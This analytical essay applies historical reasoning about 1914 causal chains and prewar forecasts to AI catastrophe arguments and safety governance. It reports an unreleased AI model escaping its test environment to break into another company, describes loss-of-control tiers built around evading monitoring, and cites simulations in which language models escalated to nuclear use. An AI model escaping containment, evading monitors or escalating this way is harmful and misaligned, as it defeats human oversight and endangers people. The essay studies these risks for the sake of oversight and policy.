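A crisis eighteen months before the First World War shows that moving armies did not automatically lead to war. During the First Balkan War, Serbian troops reached the Adriatic, and Austria-Hungary was determined to make them leave. It called up reservists and reinforced its troops in Bosnia and in Galicia, on the Russian border. Russia kept hundreds of thousands of conscripts in uniform after their service should have ended. The two armies faced each other for months, until the governments announced in March 1913 that both would reduce their forces.

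Both governments had stopped short of general mobilization. In November 1912, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, the Russian war minister, proposed mobilizing the districts that faced Austria-Hungary. The prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, objected that this could bring war with Germany, and Russia kept the conscripts in service instead. That gave it more soldiers without putting its railway mobilization timetables into effect or giving Germany a reason to mobilize.

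Leaders also had an issue to negotiate and people willing to negotiate it. Ambassadors of the great powers met in London and agreed to create an independent Albania, which kept Serbia away from the sea. Franz Joseph and Berchtold decided against war, and Germany discouraged an attack. Levy and Mulligan stress these among the differences from 1914. Early in 1913, Franz Joseph sent a personal envoy to the tsar to arrange the reductions.

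The winter crisis refutes the loose version of the timetable argument, that large military preparations run out of control by themselves. It didn't test the strict version, which concerns general mobilization by Russia or Germany, because neither country tried that. But even the strict version leaves leaders a great deal of choice, since those in 1912 saw where general mobilization would lead and found a substitute.

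The crisis ended peacefully, but the Russian army was horrified to discover that Austria-Hungary had strengthened its forces in Galicia without Russian intelligence noticing. Van Evera quotes a Russian military writer who thought this experience made Russia less willing to wait in July 1914. Kokovtsov was no longer there to object, because the tsar had dismissed him early that year.

### German intent, or many people's choices

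Fritz Fischer interpreted the same winter differently. On 8 December 1912, Wilhelm met his military chiefs, and Moltke said that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". In *War of Illusions* (1969), Fischer argued that this "war council" decided on war but postponed it, and that German leaders used the assassination to start it. On his account, Bethmann held back the generals in July 1914 so that Russia would mobilize first and look like the aggressor, which would unite Germans behind the war and might keep Britain out. Fischer believed that Germany's leaders were using the mobilization system rather than trapped by it, and that they would have gone to war even if Russia hadn't mobilized.

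Nearly all historians have since given up the claim about the war council. Fischer denied in 1988 that he had made it, though his book plainly makes it. Trachtenberg also finds that much of the behavior Fischer considered incriminating in Germany was present on the other side. Officers at French headquarters showed "unconcealed joy" on 30 July, and the French government, like Germany's, wanted the enemy to appear the aggressor.

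Two replies in the same forum defend the core of Fischer's case. Dale Copeland argues that, although the countries used similar language, France and Russia mobilized because they correctly believed Germany was about to attack, while Germany wanted a continental war before Russia grew too strong. Stephen Schuker points out that talk of preventive war in France and Russia came mostly from soldiers, who had little power there.

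The disagreement is about which outcome German leaders preferred. Fischer and Copeland think they preferred a continental war to a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Levy thinks they preferred the local war, but would have taken either over a negotiated peace as long as Britain stayed out. Bethmann's telegrams on 30 July urging Austrian restraint fit Levy's ranking, since British entry was the outcome Bethmann most wanted to avoid. Fischer accepts that this change of course was genuine, but thinks it was temporary and that Bethmann's later peace moves that day were meant to shift the blame onto Russia. Copeland treats even the pleas for restraint as a charade. Levy's reading is simpler than Copeland's, but it still holds German leaders responsible for encouraging a war in the Balkans and knowingly risking a much larger one.

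Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads the responsibility more widely. Despite its title, the book describes people in Belgrade, St. Petersburg, Paris, Vienna and Berlin making deliberate decisions without foreseeing their combined effect. Clark emphasizes Serbian nationalism and the Russian preparations of 24 and 25 July, which he thinks made a general war much more likely. Williamson's *July 1914 revisited and revised* (2014) describes how many historians held Germany fully responsible for most of a century, whereas recent research also finds Serbia more culpable, the Franco-Russian alliance more aggressive and Austria-Hungary more desperate. Trachtenberg, however, finds it strange that Clark ignores Bethmann's attempt to restrain Vienna, one of the most dramatic episodes of the crisis.

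Fischer and Clark both think that different decisions could have kept the peace, and neither position fits the choice between accident and structural pressure. Fischer thinks the important decisions were German, while Clark thinks they were spread across Europe and that no single government could therefore be sure of preventing the war by changing its own policy.

### Marking the links

Goertz and Levy offer a way to compare these accounts. They treat a causal path as a chain and ask whether each event was necessary for the next one, sufficient for it, or both. They rank links that are both necessary and sufficient as the strongest, followed by sufficient links and then necessary ones, because a necessary condition only makes the next step possible.

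A short chain for 1914, marked mostly according to Levy's chapter, looks like this:

| Link | Marking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| German support → Austria-Hungary attacks Serbia | Necessary | Vienna wouldn't have acted alone, but could still have accepted a settlement |
| Austria-Hungary attacks Serbia → Russian general mobilization | Necessary | Russia had no other reason to mobilize, but could have waited |
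| Russian general mobilization → German mobilization | Sufficient | Germany's plan depended on staying ahead of Russia |
| German mobilization → invasion of Belgium | Both | The plan included the invasion, and Germany wouldn't have invaded without mobilizing |
| Invasion of Belgium → Britain enters the war | Nearly sufficient | It won over ministers who opposed war, though the near-defeat of France might also have done so |

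Historians dispute some of these markings. Levy thinks some form of Russian mobilization was also necessary for German mobilization, because Bethmann insisted that Germany not mobilize first. Fischer would deny this.

When a link is nearly automatic, people look for the cause in the step before it. Goertz and Levy give the example of Alice, who shoots Jane through the heart. The heart damage killed Jane, but it followed almost inevitably from the shot, so we say Alice's shooting caused the death. By the same reasoning, few people blame Britain for entering the war, because the invasion of Belgium made its entry almost certain. The invasion followed from German mobilization, which followed from Russia's. This is why the political scientist Scott Sagan calls the Russian decision critical.

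The search stops at the first weak link, where somebody could realistically have acted differently. Goertz and Levy call this a turning point. If Russia could have waited, its decision to mobilize was a turning point. Somebody who thinks Russia had no real choice will look further back, to Vienna's attack on Serbia or the German blank check. Much of the disagreement over who caused the war is therefore about which links were weak.

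Taylor's answer doesn't fit anywhere in the chain, because Schlieffen's plan isn't one of its events. The plan is the reason the later links were so strong. Suppose Russia had a 50% chance of mobilizing, and that its mobilization had a 95% chance of leading to a general war. The chance of war by this route is

0.50 × 0.95 = 47.5%

Halving either number brings the result down to about 24%. Halving the first would have required persuading the Russian government in the middle of a crisis, while halving the second would have required the German army to adopt a different plan in peacetime. The best time to prevent the war may therefore have been years earlier, when people could still weaken the nearly automatic link, even though such a link draws attention to the decision just before it.

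### From automated research to rapid gains

Many arguments for AI catastrophe include a link from automated AI research to very rapid gains in AI capabilities. The dispute is over whether automating research would be enough to produce such gains. It isn't strictly necessary, because capabilities could also jump after a human discovery or a large increase in computing power.

AI research requires experiments, which need computers. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, AI researchers that think infinitely fast would only double its pace, unless they also found ways to learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well research labor can substitute for computing power, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one of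 their models, it substitutes well enough that automation could speed up progress enormously. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of the best AI models, adding more of either is of little use without more of the other. The data are too limited to show which is right.

Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI already speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. This is good evidence that automation contributes to faster progress, but it doesn't settle the question either, because both of Whitfill and Wu's models allow a speedup of that size. The models give different results when AI does nearly all the work. For now, the link is best marked as a contributing cause that could turn out to be sufficient.

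People can also interrupt this link more easily than they could have interrupted the German mobilization. A company has to keep assigning computers to the research, and OpenAI showed in September 2026 that it could stop training its most capable models for eleven days. If better evidence showed that full automation nearly always leads to rapid gains, the decision to automate would be the main cause. It would then make sense to apply Trachtenberg's first two steps to the executives who make that decision, asking whether they know what usually follows and whether they could refuse while a rival went ahead.

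### From automated military advice to escalation

The second link is from AI advice in a military crisis to escalation. AI advice clearly isn't necessary for escalation, since the governments of 1914 escalated without it. Several researchers have tested something close to whether it is sufficient by having language models play national leaders in simulated crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight invented nations over 14 turns. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model surrendered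 or fully gave way, and models met threats with a stronger response more often than with a concession.

Payne's result about deadlines is the most relevant to 1914. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but far more aggressive in games with a known final turn. This resembles Levy's argument that German generals would have grown more willing to fight as 1917 approached. A test without a deadline could therefore make a model look much safer than it would be in a crisis with one.

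The 95% is not an estimate of how often real crises would turn nuclear. The models chose from a list of actions that included nuclear strikes, nobody could die, and a model may treat such a game as a contest to win. AI companies have since released much more capable models, which may behave differently. More importantly, Payne's models made the decisions, whereas an adviser only recommends them. Advice leads to escalation only if it is aggressive and a person with authority follows it, and the simulations provide evidence only about whether the advice would be aggressive.

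In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied how much people rely on AI advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much, while those who knew nothing tended to distrust it and those who knew a lot were more balanced. Identifying an aircraft is much simpler than deciding whether to go to war, so a better test would put groups of experienced officials through a simulated crisis, give only some groups AI advice, and compare how far each group escalates.

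For now, AI advice is neither necessary nor sufficient for escalation, because a human still decides whether to escalate. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a leader can keep formal control and still have little real choice. If each side believes that the other's AI can plan and launch an attack within minutes, waiting for a human decision will seem as dangerous as a day's delay seemed to Joffre. Governments might then let AI systems order some responses on their own, which would bring the step from advice to escalation much closer to automatic. The main cause of escalation would then be the decision to hand over that authority, which a government would probably make in peacetime, as Germany did when it adopted Schlieffen's plan.

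## Foresight: what people predicted before 1914, and how structural forecasts have fared

Everyone who has explained the First World War by alliances, rivalries or mobilization plans knew the war had happened. Arguments for AI catastrophe cannot rely on hindsight, so a fairer comparison is with what people concluded from studying the same conditions before the war.

Knowing an outcome makes it look more likely than it did beforehand, an effect called hindsight bias. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how probable each of four endings had been. Students who were told that one side had won gave that side's victory a higher probability than students who weren't told the ending, 57% rather than 34% for the British and 38% rather than 21% for the Gurkhas.

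This could easily affect historians of 1914. MacMillan mentions about 300 arbitrations between countries from 1794 to 1914, more than half of them after 1890. If the archduke had survived and the peace had held, historians might now cite those arbitrations to explain why a great war was never likely.

### Four forecasts

Someone who predicts a great war can be right or wrong about its kind (whether such a war comes), its character (what it is like), its timing and the route to it.

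Friedrich Engels, in *Introduction to Borkheim* (1887), predicted a world war of unheard-of violence. Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker with no military background, summarized a six-volume study of future warfare in *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899). The British journalist Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest no longer paid, and answered his critics in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* (1912). In February 1914, five months before the July crisis, the former interior minister Pyotr Durnovo urged the tsar not to side with Britain against Germany, in *Peter Durnovo memorandum to Emperor Nicholas II of Russia*.

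| | Kind | Character | Timing | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engels | Right | Right about length and ruin, mostly wrong about a workers' victory | No date | Arms race, no trigger |
| Bloch | Wrong, on the plainest reading | Right about trenches and stalemate | No date | None |
| Angell | No firm forecast in 1912 | Right that victory wouldn't pay | No date | None |
| Durnovo | Right | Right about most of the alliances and Russia's revolution, wrong about Britain's part | No date | Trigger left open |

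### What the war would be like

The forecasters were most accurate about the kind of war it would be. Engels expected eight to ten million soldiers to fight for three to four years, with famine, bankruptcy and crowns rolling into the gutter "by the dozen". The war lasted four years and three months and brought down the emperors of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia, along with about twenty lesser German monarchs. Engels greatly underestimated the size of the armies, which mobilized more than 60 million men. His figure can look more accurate than it was because it happens to match the number of soldiers who died, roughly eight to ten million.

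The only result Engels called "absolutely certain" was general exhaustion and the conditions for a workers' victory. The exhaustion came, and the Bolsheviks took power in Russia, but revolutions failed in Germany and Hungary, and Britain and France had none. Engels was most confident in the prediction he most wanted to come true, and it was less accurate than his others.

Bloch's forecast is more impressive because he showed his reasoning. Rifles fired faster and farther than they had in 1870, and smokeless powder hid the people firing them. He cited a calculation that 100 men in a trench could put 336 of 400 attackers out of action as they crossed 300 yards. He concluded that both armies would dig in, neither would be able to reach the other, and the war would become a test of endurance, "not fighting, but famine". His main mistake was to think that one or two slaughters would persuade generals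 to stop attacking, when they kept attacking for four years.

In a notice of Bloch's death, The Spectator (1902) objected that France and Germany had recently fought a war to a decisive end, so others could too. Bloch, who reasoned from a mechanism rather than from precedents like this one, was right about the Western Front because weapons had changed since that war.

Durnovo predicted that Russia, France and Britain would fight Germany, Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire. He expected Italy to stay out of the German camp and perhaps later join Germany's enemies. *A Future Anglo-German War Will Become an Armed Conflict between Two Groups*, a fuller translation of the memorandum, adds that Bulgaria would oppose Serbia and that Romania would wait to see who was winning. He also made clear mistakes, fearing that Sweden would join Russia's enemies, expecting the French to stay on the defensive,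 and doubting that Britain could do much on land.

### Whether it would come

Bloch told the journalist W. T. Stead that a war between the great alliances was "absolutely impossible". He partly meant that it would be suicidal, since he thought any attempt would destroy the existing political order. But he also called people who prepared for such a war the real Utopians, because they expected something that could not happen. He had good evidence that nobody could win, and concluded from it that nobody would try. People could make the same mistake about AI. Even if a misaligned superintelligence would kill the people who built it, they might build it anyway because they don't believe the warning or think a competitor will build one first.

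People often accuse Angell of the same error. The World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* says this misstates his argument, which was that war was irrational. Angell had already corrected the mistake in 1912, when critics said the First Balkan War had refuted him: "it is not the likelihood of war which is the illusion, but its benefits". According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, he argued that a German army that emptied the Bank of England's vaults would cost Germany a thousand times the gold's value, because the raid would wreck the financial system that both countries depended on. In a letter of March 1913, cited in Wyne's *Disillusioned by the Great Illusion* (2014), he called an Anglo-German war "extremely likely".

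So the war didn't refute Angell, but his book deserves little credit for foresight. In 1912, he wrote that war was likely or unlikely depending on whether governments were wise or foolish, which is true but doesn't help anyone decide whether to expect war.

Engels and Durnovo did predict war. To judge how much credit they deserve, suppose that a general European war started once every sixty years on average. Someone who knew nothing about Europe and predicted one in 1887, without giving a date, would have had about a 36% chance of being right by 1914. Engels also predicted that the war would last three to four years and topple several empires. He was much less likely to get these details right by luck, so they are better evidence that he understood something about Europe.

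### When and by what route

None of the four gave a date. Engels thought war would come when the arms race reached its climax, but he gave no way to recognize the climax before the war began, so the 27 years that passed before it did could not count against his prediction.

Durnovo named two possible triggers, a clash in the Balkans or a colonial incident, and said the alliances would be the same in either case. The war did start with a Balkan clash, but his two categories covered most of Europe's quarrels.

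He was much more specific about what would follow a Russian defeat. People would blame the government for the army's failures. The parliament would attack the government, and agitators would promise land to the peasants. The army, having lost its most reliable men, would be too demoralized to keep order, and the educated opposition would be unable to control the movement it had started. This causal path is close to what happened in 1917.

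Durnovo could describe this path because Russia had been through something similar. Defeat by Japan had contributed to a revolution in 1905, which Durnovo helped to suppress as interior minister. Forecasters can sometimes predict a path when earlier events have followed part of it. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a serious incident that people managed to stop, and even that would be a poor guide if later systems were much more capable.

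### What investors and diplomats expected

If structural pressures made war likely, informed people might have noticed. The historian Niall Ferguson tested this in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market between the 1848 Revolution and the Outbreak of the First World War* (2006). He used the London prices of British, French, Prussian (later German), Austrian and Russian government bonds from 1843 to 1914. Governments at war borrow heavily and sometimes fail to repay, so their bonds should fall in price when investors think war has become more likely.

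Ferguson found that wars and revolutions often caused sharp falls in bond prices before 1880 but had much less effect afterwards. Prices hardly moved after the assassination at Sarajevo until around 22 July, more than three weeks later and just before the Austro-Hungarian ultimatum. British bonds had lost roughly 7% by the end of the month, when the London Stock Exchange closed.

A simple formula helps to interpret these movements:

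fall in price = rise in the probability of war × loss if war comes

If investors expected war to reduce a bond's price by 20%, a 7% fall means they had raised the probability of war by 35 percentage points. A change of less than 1% in early July means they had raised it by less than five points. The 20% is an assumption, but investors could have been seriously worried in early July only if they expected war to reduce the price very little.

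Outside the markets, many politicians, diplomats and journalists also thought a great war improbable, though others called it inevitable, according to Holger Afflerbach in *An Improbable War?* (2007), a collection he edited with David Stevenson. MacMillan quotes Grey saying in early 1914 that the international horizon looked calmer than it had for years. Afflerbach argues that this confidence made war more likely, because leaders took greater risks when they assumed that nobody would let a crisis escalate into a great war.

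Defenders of structural explanations can reply that prices showed only that investors saw no immediate trigger for war. This is partly right, because a constant risk doesn't move prices. An investor who had always expected a 3% chance of war each year, and a 20% loss if it came, would have wanted an extra 0.6 percentage points of interest every year, but would have had no reason to sell until the risk changed. So the calm of early July shows that investors thought the assassination unimportant, not that they thought a great war unlikely in the long run.

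The level of interest rates is a better test of long-run beliefs. In the decades before 1914, investors accepted a smaller premium for lending to the riskier powers. That suggests they were becoming less worried about war, but governments had also improved their finances and adopted the gold standard, which made their bonds safer.

Investors may also have missed the danger. Six crises between 1905 and 1913 had ended peacefully, and anyone who sold in panic during them would probably have regretted it, so investors had reason to expect the next crisis to end peacefully too. That inference was sensible if each crisis was about as dangerous as the last, but not if, as Levy argues, German leaders were growing more willing to fight.

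Ferguson's evidence counts strongly against the idea that everybody could see the war coming. It is weaker evidence that war was improbable, because investors had no special knowledge of what the German general staff wanted.

In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made a similar argument about AI. They argued that long-term interest rates should rise if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone, because in both cases people have less reason to save. Rates were low at the time, so they concluded that investors expected neither within about thirty years. But investors in 1914 failed to foresee a war that was a month away, which is a reason to be careful with this evidence.

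### A warning that failed

In December 1960, the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that unless governments restricted nuclear weapons, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years, and some of the world's bombs would explode within ten years at most. He called this a certainty. His reasoning was purely structural. If enough states had enough weapons, some would go off through accident, folly or madness, and his argument didn't depend on which of these it was.

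No nuclear weapon has exploded since then except in tests. One defense of Snow is that his conditions didn't fully hold. China tested a bomb in 1964 and Israel probably had one by the end of the decade, but "several other states" did not get one. The nuclear powers signed a partial test ban in 1963 and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. Warnings like his were useful if they helped bring about these treaties. But the American and Soviet arsenals remained enormous, so the unmet conditions can explain only part of his forecast's failure.

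Ten years without an explosion are evidence against another defense of Snow, that he was right about the danger and the world was lucky. Suppose a reader in 1960 thought Snow and an opponent were equally likely to be right. If Snow's "certainty" meant a 95% chance of an explosion within ten years, and the opponent put the chance at 20%, the reader's confidence in Snow should have fallen from 50% to about 6% after ten years without one.

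Snow's estimate looks even worse given the years since. A 95% chance over ten years corresponds to about 26% a year. If the risk were only 5% a year, there would be a 3% chance of going 66 years without the event he predicted, and at 1% a year the chance would be about 52%. The true risk has surely varied, but its average was probably much lower than he believed.

Counting quiet years can't distinguish a risk of 1% from a risk of nearly zero. We need to know how close the accidents came to disaster. In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. If such a switch fails one time in ten, three accidents like this would have a 27% chance of causing at least one explosion.

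Other accidents are more reassuring. When American bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, the conventional explosives in some of their bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion. Engineers had designed the bombs to make that very unlikely in an accident, so the outcome was not just luck. Snow was wrong to call an explosion certain, but the accident in North Carolina suggests that his alarm was justified.

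### Which warnings people remember

A few successful forecasts are less impressive when many people made forecasts. If 200 writers each have a 2% chance of being strikingly right by luck, we should expect about four of them to succeed, and a century later people will quote those four rather than the other 196.

The American Conservative marked the centenary of Durnovo's memorandum by calling Durnovo probably the most prescient of all the prewar prophets. According to *The Russian Conservatives in the Era of War and Revolution* (2017), the memorandum first appeared in print in 1922, when readers already knew about the revolution. An editor's note to one translation says the memorandum's accuracy makes a skeptic wonder when Durnovo really wrote it, although the writer Mark Aldanov investigated and found it authentic. Even if it is authentic, a memorandum that predicted a short, victorious war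 would have been much less likely to be published in 1922.

Admirers can also judge a forecast generously. Lenin (1918), in *Prophetic Words*, went through Engels's forecast line by line. He conceded that some of it had turned out differently but said little about which parts. Few crowns had fallen by then, so he argued that the tsar's was worth dozens of others. He even counted as a success Engels's remark that nobody could foresee how the war would end.

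Failed warnings get much less attention. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor examines predictions since 1918 that technology would destroy civilization. Forecasters usually start from a sound claim, that some process would be fatal if it went far enough, and then jump to the claim that it will soon go that far. The public loses interest after twenty or thirty years, often without anyone having refuted the original argument.

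In 1932, the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that bombing would wipe out European civilization in the next war. He was right about the kind of disaster but badly wrong about its severity. Bombers destroyed whole cities, but civilization survived. Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century. The biologist Paul Ehrlich was also wrong when he predicted in 1968 that there would be mass starvation in the 1970s.

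The essay has a selection problem of its own. It lists popular predictions that civilization would end, and it can have readers only if civilization hasn't ended, so every prediction on the list had to be a failure. Even if the risk of extinction had been 30% in every decade, survivors would look back and see only false alarms. This doesn't excuse the predictions by Snow and Ehrlich, because people would have survived a bomb or a famine and recorded it.

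Some alarms also look false because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor notes that industry replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Landau-Taylor counts among the failures, placed collapse in the twenty-first century in its main projection, so it is too early to judge the predicted date.

A better test is to collect forecasts without regard to how they turned out. In *Voices Prophesying War* (1966), I. F. Clarke surveyed the many stories about future wars published between 1871 and 1914. Nearly all described short wars decided by a few battles. This makes Engels and Bloch more impressive, because they disagreed with most of their contemporaries and were right. But a reader who had picked a forecast at random would have been badly misled.

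For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts over about twenty years, before anyone knew the results. Experts who explained most events by one big idea did worse than those who combined several, especially on long-range questions about their own subject. Many structural forecasts rest on one big idea. But most of Tetlock's questions were about the next few years, so his results count more against forecasts like Snow's than against those like Engels's.

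### How much trust this record earns

Forecasts that don't specify a causal path are most trustworthy about what an event will be like, provided the forecaster can explain the mechanism. Bloch could not have said where or when the war would start, but a government that believed him would have prepared for trenches, a long stalemate and food shortages. The equivalent for AI would be a prediction about how a dangerous system would behave, based on how developers train it and tested on existing systems.

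Structural forecasts deserve only moderate trust about what kind of event will happen. Engels and Durnovo were right about the war, but Bloch said it couldn't happen and Snow expected an explosion that never came. Given this mixed record and the forecasts nobody remembers, a structural argument is a good reason to take a danger seriously but not to consider it nearly certain.

Structural forecasts have earned almost no trust on timing. Yudkowsky deliberately gives no dates, which fits this record but also makes it hard to show him wrong. *AI 2027* gives dates and grades its own forecasts, though its near-term forecasts describe a path in detail. Structural forecasts have done little better at predicting how events would unfold, except where something similar had happened before, as with the revolution Durnovo predicted.

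Severity is the part of character that matters most for AI catastrophe. Engels expected the war to ruin the old order everywhere, Durnovo expected revolution to spread to the victors, and Baldwin expected the end of European civilization. All three foresaw real disasters but overestimated how far they would go. A forecast that competition between AI companies will cause serious accidents therefore has better precedents than a forecast that one of those accidents will kill everyone. But this comparison applies only to disasters that people cause and can recover from. None of these forecasters was considering an opponent more capable than humanity, so we can learn very little from their mistakes about whether people could survive one.

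## When a decision needs a path, and who must supply it

People who take a structural forecast seriously still have to decide how to respond. Some measures work only if somebody knows how the harm would come about, while others require much less knowledge of the path.

Blocking a step requires the most knowledge. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the changes that followed, such as cutting risky work off from the internet more thoroughly so that a model could no longer get out by compromising a single program. Engineers could design this safeguard because they knew which step to block, but it would not stop a model that persuaded an employee to copy files for it.

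A company can slow down without knowing which step will go wrong. OpenAI's two-week pause in August gave its staff time to strengthen several safeguards at once. Building general resilience doesn't require predicting a specific path either. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is better protected against an AI cyberattack, a human hacker and a faulty software update.

But people who want to slow AI development still need some account of why that would help. Suppose the dangerous period would last five years, with a 4% risk of catastrophe each year, or about 18% in total. Slowing down stretches the period to ten years. If the extra time lets researchers cut the annual risk to 1%, the total falls to about 10%. If the annual risk stays at 4%, the total rises to about 34%.

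Westover (2026) argues for slowing down immediately in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Westover compares waiting for proof that a model is dangerous to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. One proposed rule would stop companies from using AI models less than six months old for AI research. The rule doesn't require a path to catastrophe, but it relies on one mechanism, that AI speeds up the development of more dangerous AI. If that mechanism were weak, the rule would achieve little.

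### OpenAI's five criteria

Some rules make a causal path a condition for taking a risk seriously. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the clearest example. It deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI closely tracks an AI capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

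- **Plausible:** it is possible "to identify a causal pathway" from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track how far a model has the capability.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model leads to harm on the scale above.
- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly prevent it from following.

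Three capabilities qualified: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. For each, OpenAI set two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

Autonomous replication and adaptation did not qualify. A model with this ability could survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. OpenAI made it a "research category", which means the company studies the danger but sets no thresholds for it. OpenAI said it did this because the threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature".

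This is partly a result of how OpenAI divided up the risks. It counts a model under this heading only if the model does all this without the tracked capabilities, so a model that spread by hacking would come under cybersecurity. This makes a path harder to write, because the model has to survive without hacking.

The decision is defensible, because a company can't set a threshold until it knows what to measure. But an immature threat model may only mean that few people have worked on the problem. OpenAI was also less strict about AI that speeds up AI research. It tracks that capability even though it calls the possible consequences "hard-to-predict". Its account describes a mechanism, in which rapid progress leads to inadequate oversight, but doesn't give the steps by which thousands of people would die or the barriers along the way.

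Nuclear weapons show another problem with the criteria. They can clearly kill thousands of people, but OpenAI moved them to a research category too, partly because nobody can fully study how to build one outside classified work. The fifth criterion also makes it hard for slow harms to qualify. Accumulating damage or a gradual loss of human influence might meet it only after becoming irreversible, when tracking would be of little use.

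### Developers who have to write the paths

By contrast, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four risks that developers who sign it must assess for their most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. Signing is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

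For each risk, the developer has to write scenarios in which it might occur and then model it, which the code defines as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which the risk could come about. The code leaves the number of scenarios and their level of detail to the developer's judgment, so a careless developer could write one with little detail. But loss of control is on the list of risks from the start, so a developer has to assess it even if they can't think of a path to it.

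OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, summarizes how the company complies with the code and with a similar Californian law. It sets a much lower threshold than the 2025 criteria, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It divides loss of control into three tiers. A model in the second tier can do complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. A model in the third tier outperforms the best experts at most complex projects and can hide so well that monitoring can't rule out an escape from human control.

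These tiers describe what a model can do without specifying what it would do next. OpenAI calls them exploratory, except for those on self-improvement. It also reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model had. This practice matters more than the tiers because it means that failing to prove danger is no longer a reason to relax.

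OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach when it published the governance framework. In August, it announced that this would change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company thought the document, mostly written in 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a replacement yet. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* still used the old thresholds to rate Astra as the company's first Critical model for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still working on a new framework at the end of that month, and the announcements listed on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November don't include one. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers safeguards from training to release. OpenAI has therefore added newer safeguards but apparently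 kept the 2025 criteria.

The Hugging Face break-in also shows that knowing a path in advance can do little to prevent harm. In 2025, OpenAI had already warned that a model able to get around sandboxes and monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk. Yet nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had foreseen the path but misjudged when a model would be able to take it.

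### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A safety case requires a system's developer or operator to argue that it is safe, rather than requiring critics to argue that it is dangerous. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. British offshore oil operators have had to write safety cases since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded and killed 167 people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most advanced AI, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

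In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adopted this as an "aspirational north star". The company now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. 卜 describes the review process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines. The documents cover the model's alignment training, its containment and the live monitoring. A colleague then writes a dissenting report that looks for gaps and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, review the result, and any of them can veto the run.

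The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose reviewers agree that a training run has somewhere between a 0.1% and a 5% chance of ending in a serious loss of control, and nobody can narrow the range. The run goes ahead if critics have to prove the danger, but stops if the developer has to prove that the risk is below 1%.

| Approach | Who has to supply the argument | If nobody can supply it |
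|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 criteria | Whoever thinks a capability is dangerous | OpenAI sets no thresholds for it |
| EU code | The developer, who writes the scenarios and justifies the remaining risk | The developer shouldn't release the model |
| Safety case for training | The developer, who argues that the run is safe enough | The run doesn't start or continue |

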